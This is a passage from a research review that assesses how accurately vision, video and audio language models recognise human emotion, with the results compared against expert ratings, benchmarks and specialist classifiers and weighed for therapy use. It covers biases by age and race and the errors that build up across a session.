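A therapist often has to notice several emotions at once and judge how strong each one is. *EMONET-FACE*, by Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, describes a test that comes closer to this. The team used image generators to produce portraits of people who don't exist, with prompts that specified an emotion, an age and an ethnicity, such as a 70-year-old Hispanic woman experiencing triumph. The resulting benchmark, EmoNet-Face-HQ, has 2,500 portraits. Four psychology experts rated each one on 40 emotions, including shame, from 0 (absent) to 7 (as strong as possible).

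The experts did not agree very much, with an average weighted kappa of 0.20 between pairs across all the emotions. They agreed most on elation, amusement and anger, and slightly less than expected by chance on interest and concentration. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous faces rather than careless raters. This seems plausible, since interest and concentration probably look much the same in a still picture.

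On average, vision-language models were not reliably better than random guessing on the benchmark. Schuhmann and colleagues trained a specialist model, Empathic-Insight-Face, that reached expert level. A clinic that believed these results would conclude that general models can't read subtle emotions and that it needs a specialist model.

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*. They used the same portraits and expert ratings and also measured agreement with weighted kappa, but they changed how they asked the models for answers and how they read those answers. Before scoring any model, they chose to concentrate on the five emotions that the experts rated most consistently (elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude). For these emotions, weighted kappa between two experts is 0.468.

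#### The demand for 25 emotions

One of the benchmark's two prompts required the model to list exactly 25 emotions, each rated above zero. The experts marked only about eight emotions per portrait. A model that detected three therefore had to make up 22 more, and each one that the experts had rated zero counted as a disagreement. The software discarded any reply with the wrong number of emotions and sent the prompt again, up to 20 times.

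Judging by the benchmark's published answers, this sharply lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. The model scored −0.001 on the five main emotions with this prompt, and 0.432 on the same portraits with the other prompt, which gave worked examples and didn't fix the number.

But the demand doesn't explain every bad score, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero even with the more generous prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not stick to 25 emotions when told to, but it scored 0.527, higher than one expert's agreement with another.

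#### Reading the probability of "yes"

Even without the requirement for 25, a written list loses information. A model may detect weak signs of elation but omit it from the list, and the benchmark then records a zero for elation.

Hallmen and colleagues used a different method to recover that evidence. They asked each model 40 separate questions of the form "Does this face express elation?" Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers started the reply with "Answer:" and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token:

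$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

In one portrait, three of the four experts had marked elation as present, but Google's Gemma-4-12B left it out of its written list. The model's probability of "yes" for elation was only 0.011, so it would have answered "no" if asked directly. But that probability was higher than the one it gave for 84% of the portraits, so the model had picked up some sign of elation.

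The researchers then converted the probabilities to ratings from 0 to 7 by rank. For example, if the experts gave elation a zero in 80% of their ratings, the 80% of portraits with the lowest probabilities for elation would also get a zero, and the portrait at the 84th percentile would get a low positive rating. The researchers worked out this conversion on half of the portraits and applied it to the other half, so a portrait's own expert ratings never affected its score.

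Hallmen and colleagues tested eleven models small enough to run on a local machine, with between 1.3 and 14 billion parameters. These are the average results on the five main emotions:

| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Models' written ratings against one expert | 0.425 |
| One expert against another | 0.468 |
| Models' yes-probabilities against one expert | 0.553 |
| Empathic-Insight-Face (smaller version) against one expert | 0.555 |
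| Average of three experts against the fourth | 0.563 |

The average model's written ratings agreed with an expert's less well than a second expert's did. When the ratings were taken instead from the probability each model gave to the answer "yes", all eleven models agreed with an expert better than a second expert did. On average, they also equalled the specialist model, although they had no special training.

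About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from reading a probability instead of a written answer. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can get the first half by asking separate questions. The second half requires access to the model's probabilities, which is why the researchers used models that anyone can download. Asking for the whole written list sixteen times and averaging the replies did not improve on the original written score. This fits with GPT-4o's tendency to repeat its mistakes on the eyes tests.

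#### How good an expert is

A model can agree with an expert better than another expert does because a single expert's ratings of these portraits are erratic. For the portrait with the missing elation, one expert rated relief at 7, another at 3, and two at 0. Averaging several people's ratings removes much of this noise, and the average of three experts agreed with the fourth at 0.563.

The three-expert average is a stricter standard for the models, which averaged 0.543 against the same held-out experts. One of the eleven models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, was significantly better than the three-expert average, and six were significantly worse. So these models are better than a single expert at predicting how another expert will rate a generated face, but most are slightly worse than the average of three experts.

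The results for the other 35 emotions are harder to use because two experts agree on them at only 0.163. These emotions include shame, embarrassment and helplessness, which are much more likely to come up in therapy than elation. The models beat a second expert on these emotions too, but their readings of shame could still be wrong most of the time.

The conversion by rank is another obstacle because it requires portraits that experts have already rated for each emotion, which a clinic wouldn't have for its clients. When Hallmen and colleagues skipped it and multiplied the probability by seven instead, the models' average fell to 0.415, below the agreement between two experts. The models can order faces from least to most elated fairly well, but their raw numbers don't show how elated any one face is. Ordering might be enough to compare a client's face today with the same client's face last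 month. Nobody has shown that this works, since each portrait in the benchmark is of a different invented person.

#### Back to real photographs

Hallmen and colleagues also tried their method on FACES, a set of 2,052 photographs in which 171 real people pose six expressions. Here the models had to choose one expression for each photograph, and the researchers measured accuracy. Using yes-probabilities raised accuracy by an average of three percentage points. Six models clearly improved, three showed no clear change and two got worse.

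The researchers then removed the neutral photographs, because the generated portraits have no neutral category either. Among the ten models whose written answers passed a quality check, the average change went from a gain to a loss of 1.8 points, and only two models clearly improved. The evidence for the large improvement therefore comes only from computer-generated faces. The loss on photographs doesn't refute that evidence, since choosing one expression is a different task from rating forty.

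### Differences by age and race

The people in FACES are between 19 and 80 years old, so it can also be used to compare results across ages. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) tested five specialist classifiers on it, and all of them scored lower on people aged 69 and over than on young adults, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. Human raters also scored lower on the older faces, but by only 8.6 points.

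The kind of mistake depended on the training data. Classifiers trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs, labelled older people's neutral faces sad or angry 62% of the time. Classifiers trained on a different collection mostly failed to recognise older people's fear, disgust and anger. One product could therefore report distress when a 75-year-old client is calm, while another could miss the same client's real distress.

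Mislabeling neutral faces as sad is a particular problem for a tool that analyzes a whole session, because a client's face is neutral for much of the time she is listening. If the classifier labels her resting face as sad because of its shape, it will probably repeat the error in frame after frame. Analyzing more frames won't correct the error, and the session summary will describe an hour of sadness.

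Wang also found that retraining only the last layer of each classifier on photographs of 36 older people cut the age gap to four points or less. The earlier layers had evidently extracted the necessary information, but the last layer had learned to use it from mostly younger faces. The classifiers were not language models, and no comparable figures by age exist for the models in the NimStim and eyes studies.

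Classifiers can also be inaccurate on children's faces. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five classifiers on four sets of photographs of children. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 96% on posed studio portraits and from 49% to 64% on a larger and more varied set. Every classifier did far worse on the varied set, which suggests that accuracy on studio portraits is a poor guide to accuracy with a child in a clinic.

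The evidence conflicts on whether models read some races' faces more accurately than others. The NimStim study found no significant difference in accuracy by the actors' race or sex, though 43 actors are too few to rule out a modest difference by either. In the preprint of their eyes study, Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was more accurate on White faces than on others in the multiracial test, while people showed no difference. The abstract of the version published in *Computers in Human Behavior* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) no longer mentions this finding. The omission makes the preprint's abstract a weak basis for claiming a racial gap, though it isn't a retraction.

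By contrast, OwnYourAI's *Evaluation of cross-ethnic emotion recognition capabilities in multimodal large language models*, a vendor's summary of another study, reports that GPT-4o scored 83% on an eyes test with White faces, 86% on one with Korean faces and 94% on one with Black faces. The three tests use different photographs, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the spread. The gap between the White and Black versions is also only four photographs on a 36-item test. Together, these studies don't establish whether GPT-4o reads some racial groups better than others.

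People's facial features can also influence what a model infers about their character. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o chose the face that the researchers expected it to find more competent in 88% of 600 trials, where chance was 50%, and the one they expected it to find more trustworthy in 73%. These experiments tested judgments of character rather than mood, but a model that takes a person's features as a sign of untrustworthiness could plausibly also take them as a sign of anger.

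### Models released in 2026

Academic results come out more slowly than new models. Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4o in August and September 2024, and the journal version of their paper came out in August 2026.

The best recent evidence on still faces comes from Hallmen and colleagues' study, which includes some small models from 2026. These newer models were not clearly better than older ones. With yes-probabilities, GLM-4.6V-Flash, from 2025, had the top score, 0.592, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.570 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.565. The models' scores differed more when they wrote out their ratings. MiniCPM-V-4.6, also from 2026 and the smallest of the eleven, scored 0.288 with written ratings and 0.542 with yes-probabilities, so anyone who judged it by its written answers would badly underestimate it.

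AIMultiple, a technology research firm, has informally tested the larger commercial models. It showed twelve models 70 labelled photographs, five times each. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 67%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 63% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%. With only 70 photographs, the margin of error on a score of 67% is about 11 percentage points either way, and the firm found no statistically significant difference between any two models.

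These scores are lower than GPT-4o's 86% on NimStim, but the comparison doesn't show that models have become worse, because the photographs are different and some of AIMultiple's labels are doubtful. For one image labelled as fear, the twelve models answered "sadness" in 47 of 60 attempts. Either the models tend to make the same mistake or the label is wrong, and it is hard to tell which without a panel of human raters.

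Poor picture quality is a separate difficulty, since a dim webcam picture would give a model less information than a studio portrait. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and small versions of GPT-5, on material with missing or degraded information. All scored below 50 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms. When the face was unclear, sound made up for part of the loss. Without sound, Gemini 3.1 Flash's score fell from about 50 to 37.

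### What a still face leaves out

The actors in NimStim and the volunteers in FACES were trying to make their expressions easy to read. Clients often try to hide what they feel, but none of these tests includes people doing that. Generated portraits have a more basic limitation because the people in them don't exist, so there is no felt emotion to check the experts' ratings against.

A single picture also leaves out what the client was talking about and how she usually looks. To find out how much of the age gap came from the faces themselves, Wang measured how far points on each face had moved from their positions in the same person's neutral photograph, which removes most of the effect of that person's particular features. A system for therapy could similarly compare a client's face with pictures from her earlier sessions to help account for how she usually looks.

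## Tests on video and changing expressions

A video shows an expression appear, grow and fade, which a photograph can't. In principle, a model given video could detect that a client's face fell when the therapist mentioned her father. Most of the evidence on whether models do anything like this comes from two collections of short clips, DFEW and MAFW.

DFEW has 16,372 clips. Ten people labeled each clip, choosing from happy, sad, neutral, angry, surprise, disgust and fear. Researchers normally test models only on clips where at least six people agreed, which leaves out the most ambiguous quarter. Even among the 11,697 clips in the official test sets, all ten people agreed on only 27%.

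MAFW has 10,045 clips and adds contempt, anxiety, helplessness and disappointment, so it is closer to what clients bring to therapy. It provides a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each emotion instead of separate votes, and one clip can count as both sad and helpless. The labels in both collections record perceived emotion.

A University of Queensland study, *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, gives recent results for two small language models on the DFEW test clips, along with published scores for two specialist classifiers:

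| Model | Average recall per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, zero-shot | 39% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, zero-shot | 52% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, best fine-tuned version | 66% | 75% |
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 63% | 74% |
| S4D (specialist) | 67% | 77% |

The off-the-shelf models did clearly worse than the specialist systems, but training on DFEW brought Qwen3-VL up to about their level. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that language models can compete with specialist systems after suitable prompting or adaptation. On MAFW, which is harder, Qwen3-VL averaged 38% recall and Gemma 28% without fine-tuning, compared with 9% for guessing.

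### Whether the models use movement

A team at the University of Edinburgh tested whether models use movement by giving them the same clips with the frames in random order. A model that relies on how a face changes should do worse on the shuffled clips. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* reports the results for eight language models and two specialist classifiers.

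The team used equal numbers of clips for each emotion (100 each from DFEW and 45 each from MAFW), so that no model could gain by favouring the common ones. It scored the answers with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a model's uses of a label that were correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For example, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 28 of the 45 sad clips in MAFW, a recall of 62%. But it answered "sadness" 78 times in all, so its precision was 36% and its F1 for sadness was 0.46. Averaging F1 over all the emotions gives the model's overall score:

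| Model | MAFW | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| HiCMAE (specialist) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Shuffling the frames lowered the specialists' scores by about 15% and Gemini's by about 4%. The two Qwen models sometimes did slightly better on shuffled frames. The researchers conclude that language models treat a video as a "bag of frames", a set of separate pictures.

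How much the specialists' scores fell also depended on the emotion. On DFEW, HiCMAE's score for surprise fell from 0.57 to 0.25 and its score for anger from 0.76 to 0.60, but its score for sadness didn't fall. That makes sense, because surprise is a sudden change, while a sad face can look much the same for several seconds. A model that ignores the order of frames might therefore recognise a client's steady sadness but miss the moment when something startled her.

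The shuffling test may underestimate how well language models can use movement. The team's basic setting gave them about one frame per second, so a clip of a few seconds supplied only a few pictures, and most of the movement was lost before the frames were shuffled. Repeating the test at a higher frame rate would show whether the models can use the order of frames when the frames capture more of the movement.

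The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL and EmotionQwen, a language model specialised for emotion, on MAFW clips at 1 to 25 frames per second. Scores rose up to 5 frames per second and then fell, and at the highest rates they were lower than at one frame per second. Two other language models showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute the fall to neighbouring frames being nearly identical, so that too many of them make it harder for the model to pick out the few that matter. All four models were fairly small. The researchers left out Gemini because it offered too little control over the frames.

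### Do micro-expressions matter?

The Edinburgh researchers link these results to micro-expressions, which last between a quarter and half a second. They describe these as often the most critical signal of emotion. The idea has roots in therapy research, and the works they cite include a 1966 chapter by Haggard and Isaacs on "micromomentary" facial expressions in psychotherapy.

But the researchers assumed that micro-expressions are important and didn't test this. They didn't check how many clips contained one, or whether the people who labelled the clips relied on them. Their results give some reason to doubt the assumption, because Gemini did about as well as the specialists even though, at its default of one frame per second, it should miss at least half of all micro-expressions. Models seem to need only ordinary, longer expressions to match most of the labels they can match at all.

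Micro-expressions could still be valuable in therapy if they reveal feelings that a client is hiding. DFEW and MAFW can't show whether they do, because the labels in these datasets record the emotions observers thought they saw. Researchers would need to compare clients' micro-expressions with what the clients later say they felt, and check how often the same expressions appear without the feeling.

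### Describing the skipped frames in words

The researchers then tried to give the models information about movement without overloading them with images. Their method keeps one frame per second. The model first looks at four frames from each gap between the kept frames and writes a short description of how the face moves. It then receives the kept frames and the descriptions in chronological order and chooses an emotion. If a client smiled briefly between two neutral kept frames, the description could mention the smile.

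The method raised every score, but not by much:

| Model | MAFW | MAFW, with descriptions | DFEW | DFEW, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| EmotionQwen | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Marking the movement on the pictures themselves lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on MAFW, whether the team circled the face in red, overlaid heat maps or drew arrows to show motion. The arrows lowered it from 0.24 to 0.18, probably because the model had rarely seen such pictures in training.

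The gains from written descriptions show that the skipped frames contain something useful, but the researchers go further than the evidence supports when they treat the gains as proof that important cues lie there. One kept frame plus four from the gap makes five frames per second, the same rate at which the models did best when they simply received more pictures. The useful information could be an ordinary smile that began half a second after the kept frame, and describing it in words may not be what helped.

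### Are specialists really better?

Gemini 2.5 Flash beat both specialist classifiers on DFEW (0.60 against 0.57 and 0.56) and one of them on MAFW. It was tested zero-shot, while the specialists had trained on clips from the same collections. The open models in the study did struggle to outperform the specialists, which the paper's abstract presents as a surprising finding about even the most sophisticated language models.

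The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialists too. Disgust is so rare in DFEW that setting aside 100 disgusted clips for the test would have left only about 50 for training, and both specialists scored below 0.06 on disgust. Without disgust, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.68 for Gemini and 0.66 for HiCMAE. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model now, and the study doesn't show how Google's newer models would do.

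### Rare emotions

Gemini scored far below its average on some emotions. On MAFW, it scored 0.60 for happiness, 0.59 for fear and 0.53 for sadness, but 0.26 for both anxiety and disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness. A therapist would probably care more about the last three, because a client who feels helpless may need a different response from one who is sad.

Qwen2.5-VL shows what happens to the missed clips. The table gives its answers for five of the emotions, with 45 clips of each:

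| Reference label | Correct | Called neutral | Called sad | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helplessness | 0 | 25 | 9 | 11 |
| Disappointment | 2 | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| Anxiety | 3 | 19 | 4 | 19 |
| Sadness | 28 | 8 | – | 9 |
| Happiness | 21 | 18 | 1 | 5 |

The Edinburgh researchers blame the models' training data. Some emotion words are much rarer than others in ordinary text, so a model that learned from captioned pictures would have seen few examples of "helplessness". The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they used word counts from Google Books instead. Across the eleven emotions, the English word's frequency correlated with the model's F1 score at 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL.

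The researchers also point out that the confusion goes mostly one way. Qwen2.5-VL called 25 of the 45 helpless clips neutral and none of the neutral clips helpless. If the two expressions simply looked alike, they argue, the model should make both mistakes about equally often, as it does with anger and disgust.

Neither argument is conclusive. Eleven emotions is a small sample for a correlation, and books only roughly represent a model's training data. Common emotion words may also name the emotions with the most recognisable faces, so the rare ones would be hard to read whatever the training data. The one-way confusion also isn't limited to rare emotions. Qwen2.5-VL called 18 of the 45 happy clips neutral and only one neutral clip happy, which is as lopsided as its confusion of anxiety with neutral. Much of the problem seems to be that the model answers "neutral" whenever an expression is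 faint.

Retraining provides better evidence. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 MAFW clips, with the same number for each emotion. Its average F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.32, and its score improved for every emotion except disappointment. The model now recognised 23 of the 45 clips labelled helpless, so the clips must have contained the information it needed.

But the model, which had overused "neutral" before training, now overused "helplessness", and only about one in five of its "helplessness" answers was correct. The study compared it with the untrained model, not with one trained on an ordinary, unbalanced set, so some of the improvement may come from training on MAFW in general.

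### Wrong answers that some people share

These scores count every answer that differs from the reference label as equally wrong, even when several of the people who labelled the clip chose the same answer as the model. The Queensland researchers checked how often a model's wrong answers matched a label that at least one of the ten people had chosen.

Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL made 4,153 errors on DFEW clips where people disagreed, and 61.69% of those errors matched a minority vote. Some matches would happen by chance. A model that often mistakes neutral faces for sad ones will often agree with a minority, because people make that mistake too. To estimate how many matches chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among similar clips and counted the matches again.

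Suppose a model gets ten clips wrong, all with eight votes for "neutral". In five of them the other two people voted "sad", and in the other five they voted "angry". The model answers "sad" six times and "angry" four times, as follows:

| Minority vote | Model answers "sad" | Model answers "angry" |
|---|---|---|
| Sad (5 clips) | 4 | 1 |
| Angry (5 clips) | 2 | 3 |

Seven of its ten answers match the minority. Now deal the same ten answers out at random. Each clip has a 60% chance of getting "sad" and a 40% chance of getting "angry", so the expected number of matches is

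$$5 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.4 = 5$$

The model's general tendency to answer "sad" therefore explains a match rate of 50%. The rise from 50% to 70% must come from something it detected in the particular clips.

For Qwen3-VL, the rate after shuffling was 43.13%, and none of the 5,000 shuffles produced a rate as high as the real one. On clips where nine people agreed and one dissented, 45% of the errors matched the dissenter's vote, compared with 31% after shuffling. Gemma 4's results show why the correction is necessary. Its errors matched a minority vote slightly more often than Qwen3-VL's (64%), but its rate after shuffling was 51%, so less of its agreement reflected the individual clip.

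Many "wrong" answers are therefore reasonable readings of an ambiguous face. Across all the DFEW test clips, Qwen3-VL chose the majority label 58% of the time, a minority label 22% of the time, and a label nobody chose (or no usable label) 20% of the time. Adding the first two figures and calling the model 80% accurate would be too generous, since a single vote out of ten may be a mistake. When the researchers required at least two people to have chosen the model's answer, the share of its errors with human support fell from 62% to 34%.

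On clips where all ten people gave the same answer, Qwen3-VL's average recall was only 67%, so disagreement among people doesn't explain the remaining errors. Fine-tuning raised recall on these clips to 82%. On MAFW, which has more labels, about 70% of Qwen3-VL's errors on clips with several valid emotions matched none of the alternatives. The other 30% matched one, which was twice the rate after shuffling.

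"Neutral, possibly sad" would describe an ambiguous face more accurately than either word alone, and it would give a therapist a reason to ask the client about it. It would still describe only how the client looks to other people.

### Broader benchmarks

In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 general models on 11,072 photographs from four collections, most of them less tidy than studio portraits. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, at 61.55%. Most of the models scored below 10% on contempt, and the highest score was 20%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model called UniFER on several hundred thousand labelled faces, and it reached 68.84% overall accuracy.

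GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 23%, although GPT-4o had scored 86% on posed studio portraits. The researchers found that these models tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. If a client has a poor video connection, such a model could label her expression neutral just because the image is blurry.

*MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has eight tasks based on 6,500 short video clips, including naming several emotions at once and recognising a speaker's intentions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received no sound, had the best recognition score of the original 20 models, at 39.3%. A much smaller model that received only the audio scored 38.1%, so a good deal of the emotion in these clips must be in the voice and the words.

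*OmniOPSD* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score since then, 42.4%, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model given extra training in emotion. Small differences between papers mean little on this benchmark because another language model marks the answers, and the original marker, GPT-4o, is no longer available. *MER-R1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a Gemini model as the marker, and reported 38.4%.

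Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably improve its reading of emotion. MME-Emotion reports that models that wrote out more steps generally did better, but those models also differed in many other ways. Han and colleagues tested the same model with and without reasoning on five emotion datasets, and it did slightly better without (an average F1 of 58.5 against 58.1). Reasoning made the model more cautious, so it named fewer emotions and missed more. A written explanation may help a therapist see what a reading is based on, but it isn't evidence that the reading is right.

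### Following one person for longer

Almost none of these tests requires a model to follow a change of emotion. MME-Emotion splits source videos that show an emotional shift into clips that each have one consistent label. This makes scoring easier, but it removes the moment of change, which a therapist would most want to notice.

*Emotional capabilities evaluation of multimodal large language model in dynamic social interaction* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It compared ratings from people and from GPT-4-vision, an early multimodal model, for each of 149 utterances in 15 two-person conversations from Chinese films. Two of the conversations were set in a therapist's office. The ratings covered 16 emotions, including disappointment, confusion and doubt.

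With images alone, GPT-4-vision gave anger 4% of its total rating on average, while people gave it 11%. With text alone, the model's figure rose to 8%, which was not significantly different from the human figure. The model also found about twice as much doubt as people did, whether it had images, text or both. These averages show which emotions the model tends to rate higher or lower than people do, but not whether it agrees with them about when an emotion starts.

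The 15 conversations last between 30 and 117 seconds each and total about 17 minutes, a third of one therapy session. The model is also several generations old.

### From a film clip to a session

Film clips are in some ways easier to read than a therapy session. The people in them are acting, the camera is usually on the face that matters, and whoever cut the clip has already decided where the emotion starts and ends. In a session, a client may look at her hands for ten minutes, and the model has to find the important five seconds by itself.

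In other ways, the clips are harder than a therapy session, because the model sees a stranger for only a few seconds. Over fifty minutes, it could learn a client's habits, such as smiling when she is nervous. Current models probably would not use this information, since the order of frames made little difference to the performance of those in the Edinburgh study.

The frame rate is also a practical problem in long sessions. At five frames per second, the best rate in that study, the frames from fifty minutes of video would fill nearly all of Gemini's million-token limit, even at low resolution and without sound. A developer would have to lower the frame rate or use shorter stretches of video, and a model given only a short stretch would have no record of how the client looked half an hour earlier.

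Mistakes also accumulate over a session. On MAFW, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 28 of 45 sad clips and called 4 of 45 neutral ones sad. A fifty-minute session contains 600 five-second stretches. If the client looked sad in 60 of them and neutral in the other 540, a model with the same error rates would correctly report sadness about 37 times and wrongly report it about 48 times, so more than half of its reports of sadness would be false. Even a model that mistook only 2% of the neutral stretches for sadness would make about 11 false reports in such a session.

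## Tests on tone of voice

Many of the video tests left out the sound, so they couldn't show whether a model would notice when someone says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. Tests of audio language models include the sound, but a model can do well on many of them from the words alone.

### Scoring well on the words alone

*On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) compared two simple classifiers on MELD, a collection of lines from the sitcom *Friends*. One used the sound of the recordings, and the other used only transcripts made by speech-recognition software. The transcript classifier scored 51.5% on a version of F1 that gives common emotions more weight, and the sound classifier scored 49.3%. Using MELD's own, more accurate transcripts raised the transcript score to 60.9%.

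Some collections make it even easier to identify the emotion from the words. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, report that OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 reached 90.7% accuracy on one such collection, eNTERFACE, whose creators wrote each sentence to express a particular emotion.

Judging emotion from words alone fails when actors say the same sentence in several emotions, because the transcript is the same every time. It would also fail with a client whose words don't match her feelings.

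### The LISTEN benchmark

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark designed to separate the effect of the words from that of the voice. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions, and its clips last 3.5 seconds on average. In the first of four conditions, the words are neutral, as when an actor says "Kids are talking by the door" in an angry voice. In the second, the words and the voice express the same emotion. In the third they conflict, and in the fourth there are no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

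A model that overuses one answer can score well or badly by luck. To allow for this, the researchers worked out how accurate each model would be if it kept its answering habits but ignored the clips:

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the model's answers that are emotion $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of clips with that label. Suppose a model answers "neutral" 80% of the time and "sad" 20% of the time without using the clips, and 10% of the clips are labeled neutral and 30% sad. It would be right 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 14% of the time.

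The table gives each model's accuracy from the recording alone, as a percentage, with the accuracy expected from its answering habits in brackets:

| Model | Neutral words | Matching cues | Conflicting cues | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 (12.8) | 37.6 (16.9) | 36.9 (22.5) | 15.7 (9.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 (10.7) | 30.7 (12.3) | 35.8 (15.5) | 18.0 (12.0) |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 (11.3) | 42.4 (15.8) | 37.4 (26.7) | 21.0 (12.6) |
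| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 (10.9) | 36.6 (14.1) | 38.5 (29.5) | 22.7 (11.4) |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 (11.5) | 36.0 (15.6) | 36.0 (31.0) | 22.7 (11.5) |
| Always the commonest label | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

When the words were neutral, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 34.9% of the time. A model that used only the words would answer "neutral" every time and be right at most 16.9% of the time, so Gemini must have used the voice. This result doesn't fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen".

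Still, the neutral words seem to have biased Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly towards answering "neutral". When the voice was sad, it answered "neutral" 55% of the time and "sadness" 39%. When the voice was neutral, it answered "sadness" 11% of the time. So an answer of "sadness" is some evidence of a sad voice, but an answer of "neutral" is very weak evidence that a client sounds all right.

The researchers also gave the models a transcript along with the recording. When the words were neutral, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%, even though the recording already contained the same words.

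When the words and voice matched, the voice added little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from the transcript alone, slightly more than from the recording. The largest gain from replacing the transcript with the recording was five points, for Baichuan-Omni-1.5.

On sounds without words, every model did worse than a program that always gave the most common label. Each model still did better than if it had given the same mix of answers at random, so they all got some information from the sounds, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, answered "neutral" for nearly every emotion. The test may account for some of the errors. In one example, the recording contains only a laugh, but the question asks about "the literal meaning of this statement". The model answered "happiness" and got no credit because the reference label was "excitement".

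LISTEN has no human scores, so it doesn't show how much better a person would do on the same clips. The developers have since released newer models.

### Sarcasm and hidden distress

LISTEN's conflicting clips are sarcastic lines from television. In one, a character says that a party is fantastic and that hearing about it never gets old. The reference label for the voice is anger, but the model answered "excitement".

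When the models had the recording, their usual mistake was to misidentify the emotion behind the sarcasm. They labelled many sarcastic clips "ridicule" or "frustration" regardless of that emotion. They often detected that the words were insincere but couldn't tell anger from disgust or sadness. No model beat 39.0%, the score for always giving the most common label, unless it also had a transcript.

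Hidden distress is probably harder to detect than sarcasm. In both cases the speaker's words are more positive than her feelings, but a sarcastic speaker usually wants people to notice and exaggerates the tone, while a client hiding distress is trying to sound normal. Sarcasm is also often recognizable from the words alone, as in the line about the party, but distress isn't recognizable from the words "I'm fine". On the other hand, a therapist may only need to know that the words and the voice disagree, and LISTEN gives no credit for detecting the conflict but naming the wrong emotion.

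Other tests include speech in which tone and words conflict without sarcasm. In one example from *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026), a soldier records a loving message to his parents in a terrified voice. Most of the speech models tested in that paper did well on three standard collections, but their accuracy fell when tone and words conflicted. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on synthetic speech with the same kind of conflict and found that they judged emotion mostly from the words.

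People's words and tone of voice rarely conflict as clearly as they do in a test script, so milder conflicts matter too. Jing and Laban measured these in ordinary clips from three collections, including unscripted opinion videos. They placed the words and the voice on scales of valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems) and calculated the distance between them. In all three collections, models given the recording were more likely to name the wrong emotion when the mismatch was greater.

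Mismatch did not have this effect on conventional classifiers that the researchers trained on the same measurements, and if anything it helped them. A classifier can learn from examples that cheerful words in a tense voice tend to go with a particular label, and then use the mismatch to predict that label.

The measure of mismatch is rough because it averages ratings of single words, so the "not" in "not happy" has no effect. Still, it agreed fairly well with human judgements of mismatch (a correlation of 0.65), and the main result held when the researchers rebuilt the measure without the word ratings. But they had to leave out very short replies such as "Okay", which had no rated words, and in therapy tone often matters most in such replies.

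### Where the tone gets lost

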